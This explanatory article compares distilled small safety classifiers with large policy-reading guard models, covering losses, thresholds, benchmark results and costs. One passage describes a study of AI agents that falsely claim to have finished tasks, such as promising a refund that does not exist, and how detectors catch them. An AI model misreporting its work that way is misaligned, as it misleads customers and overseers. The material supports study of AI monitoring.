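# When to distil a safety evaluation task into a small model and when to keep a large one

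## What guard models, judges and distillation are

AI developers and online platforms use language models to check users' prompts and other language models' output against a policy, which is a written statement of what the operator allows and forbids. A guard model labels a prompt, an answer or an action as allowed or not, usually during the conversation, so that the operator can block anything that isn't. A judge grades another model's output, usually afterwards, and developers use the grades to evaluate or train models.

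*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model that Meta released for anyone to download. The model's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format for the model's output. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant tells him to steal one from the zoo. If the instruction is to assess the user, the model outputs "safe", since there is nothing wrong with the question. If the instruction is to assess the assistant, it outputs "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning on the next line.

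A judge is a model that scores another model's answers. For example, a developer who wants to know before release what harmful answers people could coax out of a new model can send it many prompts and have a judge score the results for harmfulness. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) uses a guard model for this, so the same model can serve as both guard and judge. Other judges use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, each of which an answer either meets or fails.

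Checkers also differ in how they get the policy, and much of the later disagreement depends on this difference. In the traditional method, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and a classifier learns to tell the safe ones from the unsafe ones. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, and someone has to retrain it when the rule changes. The models in OpenAI's release take both the policy and the content as input, and reason about how the policy applies to the content before giving a verdict. A forum for video-game players could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it by pasting it into the input.

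Llama Guard lies between the two. Its input includes the list of categories, which an operator can replace, but Meta also fine-tuned the model on several thousand labelled examples. A model trained that way might learn the usual categories and ignore the list. To make this less likely, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list in some training examples and changed the label to "safe".

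### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020) traces the idea to work by Bucila and colleagues in 2006. The version most people now have in mind comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015).

Distilling a guard model is fairly routine. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) describe a complete example in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They first gathered about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. They then compared several candidate teachers on a benchmark, chose the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, and had it label every prompt as safe or as one of seven harm categories. The teacher often failed to flag personal information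 in a synthetic dataset made up entirely of such information, so they added the missing label to all 1,711 of those rows before training.

Next they trained a range of students on the labels. Safe prompts made up 67.9% of the corpus, and a student can do well on such a corpus by answering "safe" too often. The researchers therefore gave the rarer harm categories more weight. When they removed the weighting for one of their smallest students, the share of harmful prompts it flagged fell from 48.7% to 26.0%.

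The last step was to set a threshold. A student outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the operator treats any case that scores above the threshold as harmful. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

They also kept a test set that the teacher never labelled. If the teacher had labelled it, the results would have measured fidelity, which is how often the student gives the same verdict as the teacher, whether or not that verdict is right.

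### The loss, and what soft labels add

The students in that recipe learned from hard labels, the teacher's final verdicts. Hinton and colleagues proposed also using soft labels, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer. In their example, an image classifier given a picture of a BMW may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it assigns "carrot". Those ratios contain information about how the teacher generalises that the answer "BMW" alone leaves out.

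A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each possible label and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ pulls them closer together. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct label, the student's training minimises

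$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, q(1)\big) + \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(T)\,\|\,q(T)\big)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the correct label: about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they part. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's probabilities. The factor $T^2$ is there because raising the temperature shrinks the second term's pull on the student by roughly that amount. (Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy too. The two forms differ by a quantity that does not depend on the student, so the training comes out the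 same, and textbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) now print the divergence.)

Raising the temperature makes differences in the teacher's confidence easier for a student guard to learn. Suppose a teacher gives one prompt a 0.9999 probability of being unsafe and another 0.98. The hard label is "unsafe" for both, and the probabilities are nearly the same. At a temperature of 4 they become 0.91 and 0.73, so the student can learn that the second prompt is closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found some teachers so overconfident that without this softening their probabilities gave a student almost no information beyond the hard label.

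Guard models use the combined loss. Lee and colleagues train theirs on the teacher's probabilities and hard labels, without a temperature. Some of the hard labels come with an existing dataset. The teacher provides the rest, labelling a newly generated example as harmful when the score it gives the example passes a threshold. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) also combines the teacher's probabilities with hard labels, but uses the correct labels so that the student doesn't merely reproduce the teacher's predictions, including its errors.

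The best-known evidence for soft labels may overstate how much they help guards, because it comes from a speech-recognition model with 14,000 labels, and a guard may have only two. Hinton and colleagues trained that model on 3% of their data. Its accuracy on each short frame of sound was 44.5% with hard labels and 57.0% with soft labels, against 58.9% for a model trained on all the data with hard labels. Müller and colleagues argue that the information soft labels carry about how the teacher generalises grows in proportion to the number of classes, so distillation is much less efficient when there are few. They merged the ten classes of a standard image dataset into two and trained a small student on the result. Ordinary distillation raised the student's accuracy by 1.0 percentage point. The gain was 2.3 points when they made the teacher learn its own subclasses within each class and trained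 the student on those. By the same reasoning, a teacher that sorts harm into categories should be more instructive than one that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

### Why a closed teacher usually gives only text

Soft labels require access to the teacher's probabilities. These are available from an open-weight model such as Llama Guard, where the probability of the first word of the verdict serves as the score. With a closed model, which a company serves only through its own interface, the developer usually gets only text. Researchers call distillation from text alone black-box distillation, and *SODA* (2026) describes it as the practical reality for anyone whose teacher is GPT-5 or Claude. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message from GPT-5 models stating that the interface does not support log-probabilities with reasoning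 models. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's documentation lists the log-probability field as one that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes another obstacle. Matching probabilities word by word requires the teacher and student to split text into the same units, which closed teachers usually do not allow either. This matters less for guards, because the probability of "unsafe" is a single number whatever the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues distilled Llama Guard 3 into a model from a different family without running into this problem.

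*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much a student loses when it has only the teacher's text, though on competition mathematics rather than safety. A small student solved 15.6% of the problems before training, 17.3% after training on the teacher's written answers, and 32.8% after training with the teacher's probabilities. The gap between the last two figures somewhat overstates the value of the probabilities, because that method also trained the student on its own attempts and the text method did not. A third method, which used only the teacher's text but graded the student's attempts against rubrics of 4 to 12 items, reached 45.9%. A closed teacher can therefore supply a rich signal if the developer collects more than the final answer. A bare "safe" or "unsafe" is about the least informative output to collect. A developer could at least give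 the closed teacher the same prompt twenty times and treat the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a crude probability, at twenty times the price.

### Encoders, small generative models and probes

An encoder reads a text once and outputs a label, without generating any words. DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, is a typical one. The version that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained outputs seven scores, one for each category of harm, and classifies the text as "safe" when none of them passes the threshold.

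A small generative model writes its verdict as text, as a large one does. One example is a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, for which only a small add-on, 1.75% of the model's size, was trained.

A probe is an even smaller classifier that reads a larger model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains probes to reproduce Llama Guard 3's verdicts from the activations of the model being monitored. Since that model has to process the text anyway, the probe adds very little computation. However, attaching a probe requires access to the model's internals, and a probe ordinarily works only on the model it was trained on, a restriction this paper aims to loosen.

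### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A guard can fail by passing something harmful or by blocking something harmless. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues publish the counts for their teacher and two of its students, on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, passed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 4,241 | 1,520 | 29 | 571 |
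| DistilBERT (encoder) | 4,442 | 1,319 | 62 | 538 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (small generative) | 4,078 | 1,683 | 23 | 577 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the model flags. DistilBERT flagged 4,442 out of 5,761, or 77.1%, and missed the other 1,319. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the model flags, which for DistilBERT was 62 out of 600, or 10.3%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which was 4,442 out of 4,504, or 98.6%.

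That precision is high mostly because the test set holds almost ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If only 1% of 100,000 prompts were harmful, DistilBERT with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch about 770 harmful prompts and block about 10,200 harmless ones, for a precision of 7%. The false-positive rate would probably be lower for ordinary users, because the researchers deliberately picked many harmless prompts that look like violations. Still, a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common harmful prompts were in the test.

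Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. For example, a model might score three harmful prompts at 0.95, 0.60 and 0.35, and three harmless ones at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the harmful prompts and blocks nothing harmless. Lowering it to 0.3 catches all three but also blocks the harmless prompt at 0.40. Raising it to 0.7 catches only one. No threshold gets all six right because one harmless prompt scores higher than one harmful prompt, which only a better model can fix.

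Some guards let the operator choose how strict to be. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe in a strict mode or as safe in a loose one. Choosing a good threshold requires harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues left theirs at 0.5 because their development set contained no harmless prompts, so tuning on it would have lowered the threshold without showing how many harmless prompts would be wrongly flagged.

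An operator can change a threshold quickly, but this only moves the cutoff along a ranking that the student has already learned from its examples. For some rules, learning from examples is enough. Llama Guard's guidelines count any reply to a person who expresses an intent to self-harm as a violation unless it links to appropriate health resources, even if the reply is kind. Few people would guess this rule, but a student could learn it from a good set of labelled examples. Examples may not be enough for judging whether an AI agent exceeded its authority, because the answer depends on what someone authorised that particular agent to do, and the training examples may contain nothing like it. The choice between distilling, keeping a large model and using both therefore depends on which judgments a student can learn from examples in advance and which a model must work out when the case arrives.

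## The case for a small distilled model

People who favour distillation have in mind tasks where the question stays the same and only the messages change. For example, a chat service may have to decide a million times a day whether a message asks for help with violence or fraud, under a policy it settled last year. If it uses a large model, it pays on every message for abilities the task doesn't need, such as writing poetry and debugging code. They argue that a small model trained only on this question performs nearly as well on it as the large model. The small model answers in milliseconds, runs on the service's own machines so that no message leaves them, and always gives the same verdict on the same message.

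A small distilled model also costs less to run, so a service can check more of its messages. Suppose a large model catches 74% of the harmful messages it checks and a distilled student catches 71%. If the service can afford to run the large model on only a random tenth of its traffic, it will catch about 7% of all harmful messages. It can run the student on all of its traffic and catch 71%, so the three-point difference in recall hardly matters for that service.

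### Llama Guard's students on an ordinary processor

Those two recall figures come from da Cruz Filho and colleagues at Quickium, a Brazilian technology company, who released their study in August 2026 without peer review. Their recipe tests most of the argument. They wanted a guard for machines with no graphics processor, where models with billions of parameters take seconds to answer.

Their 6,361 test prompts, which the teacher never labelled, fall into four sets. The main one has 1,176 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. The second has 3,000 harmful prompts with adversarial phrasing, meant to get past a filter. The third has 600 harmless prompts, and the fourth is a development set of 1,585 harmful ones. For each of the seven harm categories, the researchers computed F1, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are. For example,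 a model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.45. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the seven categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, main set | Macro-F1, adversarial set | False alarms on harmless prompts | Median time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | no figure |
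| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| TextCNN | about 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |
| BiLSTM | about 4 million | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% | 1.3 ms |
| Word-count baseline | not applicable | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | 1.1 ms |

The teacher scores about 0.05 higher than the best neural student on the main set. DistilBERT scores higher than its teacher on the adversarial set, but the margins of error overlap, and the researchers claim only that it matches the teacher there. Matching the teacher is still a good result for a model about 120 times smaller. On the plain decision to block or pass, the Qwen student has a recall of 0.708, compared with 0.736 for the teacher.

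The researchers describe the Qwen student's lower false-alarm rate as a real advantage over both versions of Llama Guard they tested. The advantage is clear only against the 1-billion-parameter version, which flagged 11.5% of the harmless prompts. The student raised just six fewer false alarms in 600 prompts than the 8-billion-parameter teacher, and those margins of error overlap too.

The timings come from a six-core desktop processor handling one prompt at a time. On two virtual cores, about what a small rented server offers, DistilBERT took 28 ms and the Qwen student 179 ms. The Qwen timings are for a version compressed to 8-bit numbers, and compression lowered its macro-F1 on the main set from 0.503 to 0.467, so an operator can't get both the accuracy and the speed in the Qwen row. The researchers did not time the teacher, so the study is better evidence that the small models are fast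 enough for a chat than of any particular speed-up. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) does report a speed-up, with latency up to 17 times lower for a small encoder than for guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters.

The extra weight on rare harm categories was the only part of the recipe that clearly mattered. When the researchers removed it from TextCNN, macro-F1 on the main set fell from 0.422 to 0.251, and F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. False alarms also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, but only because the model flagged fewer prompts of every kind, including harmful ones. The researchers ran this comparison once, on one of their smallest student models. The same kind of network scored 0.451 in the main table, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 in this study probably mean little, but the drop of 0.17 is far larger.

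### What the average hides

The two best-known students in the study have almost the same macro-F1, 0.503 and 0.500. Their F1 by category on the main set looks quite different:

| Category | Test prompts | Teacher | Qwen2.5-0.5B | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
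| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

The Qwen student scores 0.05 below the teacher on average but 0.14 below it on self-harm (0.542 against 0.684). DistilBERT nearly matches the teacher on self-harm but scores 0.11 lower on harmful advice. With 76 to 100 test prompts in these categories, the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain, but an operator who picked a student by its average could end up with one that is weak in a category where a missed prompt may lead to a death. Scarce training data may partly explain the weakness on self-harm, since the whole corpus contains only about 1,300 self-harm prompts. Adding 22,000 prompts of all kinds to TextCNN's training data raised its self-harm score by 0.07 but barely changed its average.

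The word-count baseline is a logistic regression on how often words and short strings of characters appear, trained on the same teacher labels as the neural students. It beats all of them on the main set, but it also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts. The main set contains only harmful prompts, so a model that flags too readily loses points there only when it picks the wrong category. Choosing a guard by its main-set score alone would therefore mean choosing the worst one in the table for ordinary users.

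Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also support the case for small models by arguing that a bigger one wouldn't be better at identifying harmful advice, a category they consider badly defined. They had widened it to include harm presented as advice, and every model they tested did badly on it. On the full benchmark, the teacher and a network of 4 million parameters both had an F1 of about 0.20. The researchers may be right about the definition, but the students learned from the teacher's labels, so we would expect them to fail where the teacher does. A model much larger than 8 billion parameters might do better, but the researchers didn't have the hardware to try one. They also didn't check their test labels, which they converted from other benchmarks' categories, against human judgment.

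### Students that outscore their teachers

A student can do better than its teacher if it has another source of information. In an early example from 2024, Lee and colleagues added synthetic training examples to an existing labelled dataset. Their 435-million-parameter student reached an average F1 of 0.736 on four benchmarks, against 0.708 for its teacher, Llama Guard 3. The student cost 26% as much to run on the same rented GPU and needed about an eighth of the memory.

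The average again combines quite different results. The student beat the teacher on ToxicChat (0.628 to 0.486) and WildGuardMix (0.758 to 0.685), but lost narrowly on HarmBench and by a wide margin on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (0.724 to 0.806). WildGuardMix also supplied the training data, including labels that did not come from the teacher, which gave the student an advantage there unrelated to distillation. Even without the synthetic examples, the same small model averaged 0.727. The experiment shows that a student can match its teacher overall, but it is less clear that the student learned this from the teacher.

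Lee and colleagues also used the student offline, as the scorer in an automated search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The search took about 9 hours instead of 17. The teacher then gave the prompts it found an average harmfulness score of 0.82 out of 1, so the student had mostly led the search to prompts that the teacher also rated harmful. When two older small classifiers did the scoring, the teacher's average was zero.

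In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a small safety classifier for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in one sentence. Six people and six language models labelled a sample, and the researchers kept the three models that agreed best with the people. Those three then labelled about 26,000 training texts, so the classifier is in effect distilled from all three. It has 0.85 million parameters, takes up 3.2 megabytes and retrains in under two minutes. The Singapore government offers it to its own developers as a safety module.

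On a benchmark of Singlish, the mixed English spoken in Singapore, the small model scored an F1 of 88.1, against 69.6 for the best commercial filter and 60.6 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. On 391 test cases collected with native speakers, it led in Chinese and Malay but trailed several competitors in Tamil. Adding machine-translated Tamil examples to its training data made it worse.

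Most comparisons test a small model trained on thousands of relevant examples against a large one trained on none, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of training. A pilot by Tan and colleagues came closer by comparing their small classifier with a Llama Guard 3 8B fine-tuned on Singlish data. The small model scored 82.9 to the large one's 82.1 on their own test set, but the large one led 89.8 to 85.8 on the Singlish benchmark. Fine-tuning Llama Guard took 16 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, while training the small classifier took a minute on an ordinary processor. Local examples made far more difference than size. A classifier of the same design as the small one averaged 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets.

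LionGuard 2 is a small classifier, but it relies on a closed OpenAI model to turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Every message must therefore be sent to OpenAI, and the embedding step accounts for most of the waiting time. If OpenAI changes the embedding model, Tan and colleagues may have to retrain LionGuard 2. Using an open embedding model would avoid this dependence on OpenAI, but the open ones they tested scored at least 20 points lower on the Singlish benchmark.

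### Small models that had no teacher

Some of the best results for small models involve no distillation. These results show that a small model can do a task well enough, which distillation requires, but not that a teacher's labels would have been good enough to train it.

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a separate small model for each of 15 large Reddit communities, using 10,000 comments per community, half of which human moderators had removed. The best small model agreed with the moderators 77.9% of the time. GPT-4o, which was given the community's rules but not trained on its moderators' decisions, agreed 65.8% of the time, and showing it two or four examples did little to close the gap. The small models caught far more of the removed comments, but the large models were right more often when they flagged a comment. One small model removed the comment "Very succinctly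 stated", a reply to a post of more than 300 words, but all the large models left it up.

These "small" models have 8 billion parameters or more, as many as the teacher in the Quickium study, and GPT-4o is an old model by now. The test may also have been unfair to GPT-4o. The moderators made their decisions in 2016 and 2017, but the researchers fetched the rules from Reddit when they ran the study, so GPT-4o was probably applying newer rules than the moderators had. Only the trained models had seen the moderators' decisions, which showed what they really enforced. The argument for distilling fixed tasks is most convincing when written rules are a poor guide to practice, because examples then teach a model more than the rules do. OpenAI acknowledges that trained classifiers can beat its policy-reading model.

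Training small models on a community's decisions didn't always work. They averaged 91% accuracy on a debating forum but only 60% on AskReddit, where random guessing would get 50%.

An even simpler model can outperform a large one when the labels come from a record of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies AI agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't, for instance by telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the database holds no refund. Advani trained classifiers on word frequencies in customer-service transcripts and, for a second benchmark of coding agents, on the sequence of calls the agent made to other software. The paper compares these classifiers with judges such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

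He measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5. On tasks absent from training, the word-frequency detectors reached 0.83 for customer service and the call-sequence detectors reached 0.95 for coding, while the best judge reached 0.64 and 0.54 respectively. If people could review only a tenth of the customer-service transcripts, they would see 72% of the false claims if the small detector chose the transcripts and 13% if the best judge did. The small detectors took about a millisecond to reach a verdict, compared with four seconds for the judge.

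The judges did badly because they treated confident closing remarks as evidence that the agent had done the job, and agents that falsely claim success also make such remarks. A classifier trained on outcomes learned not to rely on them. On the customer-service tasks, Advani identified false claims partly by searching the agent's last message for phrases like "successfully", which a classifier could have learned to spot. However, a detector that wasn't given the last message did almost as well, and the labels for the coding tasks came from a database field rather than the agent's wording.

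On this task, a fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than the word counts. However, when a detector trained on airline conversations was tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69, and it took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to bring that back to around 0.8. Half of the transcripts flagged at the one-in-ten rate were false alarms. Advani recommends using the detector to choose what people should review and advises against letting it act alone.

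If he had distilled one of those judges instead, the student model would also have learned to rely on confident closing remarks. A student model picks up its teacher's systematic errors, so distilling from the available teacher can be a bad choice even when the task suits a small model very well.

### The same verdict twice

Supporters of small models also value consistency, and large judges are less consistent than most users expect. Users usually try to make a model repeatable by fixing its version and setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each under those conditions. The steadiest changed 0.13% of its verdicts between identical runs, and the least steady changed up to about 10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both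 papers suggest that the cause may be how cloud services run models, for example by processing many customers' requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of one judge's outcomes changed on a rerun. The judges in that study were choosing the better of two answers, which were often nearly equal, so a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" may well be steadier. The paper warns that safety classification would need its own measurement.

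A new version of a large model can be worse at the task than the one it replaces. Zhan and colleagues compared the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o on the same Reddit comments. Recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7%, and the newer release misclassified 2,166 comments that the older one had classified correctly. An operator relying on GPT-4o would have caught about a fifth fewer of the comments it was looking for, without changing anything in its own setup.

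An operator can avoid unexpected version changes by running its own copy of a model on its own hardware, and this works for a large open-weight model as well as a small one. The only advantage of a small model here is that more people can afford to run it. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. If a distilled model misses a certain phrasing, it will miss it every time, and anyone who discovers the gap can exploit it repeatedly.

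### When the saving pays for the training

Distillation costs money before it saves any. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of labels, training and testing, $c_L$ the large model's cost per case and $c_S$ the student's. The student has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_L - c_S}$$

cases. To illustrate, take a fixed cost of $20,000, a large model at $0.002 a case and a student at $0.00002. The student saves $0.00198 on each case, so $N$ is about 10.1 million. A service with a million messages a day gets there in ten days. A company that reviews 10,000 agent transcripts a month would need 84 years.

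The break-even point depends little on the student's price and much more on the large model's. If the student cost a quarter as much as the large model, roughly the ratio that Lee and colleagues measured, the break-even point would move only to 13.3 million cases. If the large model's price halved, the company would need 20.4 million.

Most of the $20,000 would pay people to collect realistic cases, label a test set by hand and find out where the student fails. Computing would cost little. At $0.002 per prompt, a large model could label all 97,000 prompts in the Quickium corpus for $194. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' teacher model labelled them in about eight hours on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

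They have to do much of that again whenever the policy changes. If each revision costs $R$, the student goes on saving money only when the number of cases between revisions exceeds $R / (c_L - c_S)$. For a revision that costs $5,000, this is about 2.5 million cases. A service with a million cases a month, which saves $1,980 a month on running costs, would fare as follows:

| Policy revisions | Yearly saving after revisions | Time to recover the first $20,000 |
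|---|---|---|
| None | $23,760 | 10 months |
| One a year | $18,760 | 13 months |
| One a quarter | $3,760 | over 5 years |
| One a month | a loss of $36,240 | never |

A service twenty times the size could revise its policy every month and still save substantially by using a distilled model. But the old student model would keep applying the old policy until its replacement was ready.

Apple researchers have tried to make revisions easier. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a distilled student with 149 million parameters that looks up similar labelled queries in a store before it classifies a new one. A music app might block a search for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed" because its guard fails to identify this as a song title. Adding an entry to the store can fix that without retraining.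 The researchers report that the student reaches 98.5% of the performance of WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters, and responds in under 6 ms at 300 queries a second. An operator would still have to test each change, which is most of the work in a revision.

The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful and the student's recall is 2.8 points lower than the large model's, as the Qwen student's was. For every 100,000 messages, the student saves $198 but misses 28 more harmful ones, so the saving is gone if each extra miss costs the operator more than about $7. DistilBERT missed fewer harmful prompts than its teacher, but its false-alarm rate was 5.5 points higher. At that rate it would wrongly block about 5,400 more messages in every 100,000, and the same $198 would cover less than four cents for each. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower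 on ordinary traffic, but even with a tenth as many extra blocked messages, the saving would cover only 36 cents for each.

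## The case for a large model that reads the policy

These calculations assume that the operator already has examples of what its policy forbids, and that the policy will stay the same for a while. People who prefer a large model are thinking of situations where those assumptions fail. For example, a marketplace that bans the sale of prescription medicines might decide to let licensed pharmacies list them. A distilled student would keep blocking the pharmacies until someone retrained it, but a model that reads the policy could apply the exception to the next listing.

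For other questions, such as whether an agent exceeded its authority, no number of training examples would be enough. Suppose an AI agent emails a contract to someone outside the company. Some employers allow this and others forbid it. A classifier whose only input is the action has to give every employer the same verdict, so if 60% of employers allow the action, the classifier can't be right for more than 60% of them. A model that also takes the employer's policy as input can give different employers different verdicts, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

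Supporters of large models also expect them to use general knowledge on cases that nobody has labelled, such as a scam that first appeared last week. A large model can explain its verdict by citing the rule it applied, which helps moderators answer appeals.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

The best-known model of this type is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The operator can read the model's reasoning, choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, and set the format of the verdict, such as a single digit or a record with the number of the violated rule and a short justification.

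ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing the policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few short borderline examples. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words) work best, although the model can give reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies in the same input makes the model slightly less accurate.

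OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning its general-purpose open models, following an approach it had developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. To train that tool, OpenAI gave a model labelling tasks under a policy and rewarded it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. Like a traditional classifier, Safety Reasoner learned from labelled examples. But because the policy was part of the input, it could learn the skill of applying a policy, which carries over to policies it has never seen.

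OpenAI did not directly train the written reasoning in gpt-oss-safeguard. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) warns that the reasoning can therefore contain invented material, including policy language that isn't in the operator's policy. A moderator who wants to use the explanation in an appeal should first check that any rule it cites is in that policy.

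### What the scores show

The same report compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and the open models before fine-tuning on three tests. In the first, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The other two tests are public. One is a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and the other is ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to a chatbot.

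| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The multi-policy figures understate accuracy on a single policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

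The table supports training a model to apply policies much more strongly than it supports making the model large. Fine-tuning raised the 120-billion-parameter open model's multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points, but the fine-tuned model scored only 2.7 points higher than its 20-billion-parameter counterpart. The smaller fine-tuned model did slightly better on ToxicChat. OpenAI was surprised that such small models beat gpt-5-thinking on the multi-policy test.

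OpenAI chose the policies and labels for that test, and it used its own internal policies on the 2022 set, so both tests may favour its models. ToxicChat is a fairer test. Both model sizes scored about 79 to 80% on it with a short handwritten policy, while Lee and colleagues' student, which had beaten its teacher, scored 63%. The two teams may not have run the benchmark in the same way, but a gap that wide suggests it helps to tell a model what the benchmark counts as toxic.

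### When OpenAI recommends it, and what it costs

OpenAI says its approach works especially well when a harm is new or changing and the policy has to adapt quickly, when the domain is too nuanced for smaller classifiers, when the developer has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk, and when speed matters less than accurate labels with explanations.

OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and uses a lot of compute to have Safety Reasoner apply them carefully. It then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks are real. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute.

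OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes too much time and compute to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI itself uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner sees and, in some cases, runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. Time and compute matter much less to a company that reviews only 10,000 agent transcripts a month, like the one in the earlier example.

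### Nuance with and without labels

OpenAI's advice seems contradictory. OpenAI recommends the reasoning model for nuanced domains that are difficult for smaller classifiers, but also says that a dedicated classifier may be preferable "for higher performance on more complex risks". It gives no figures for either claim.

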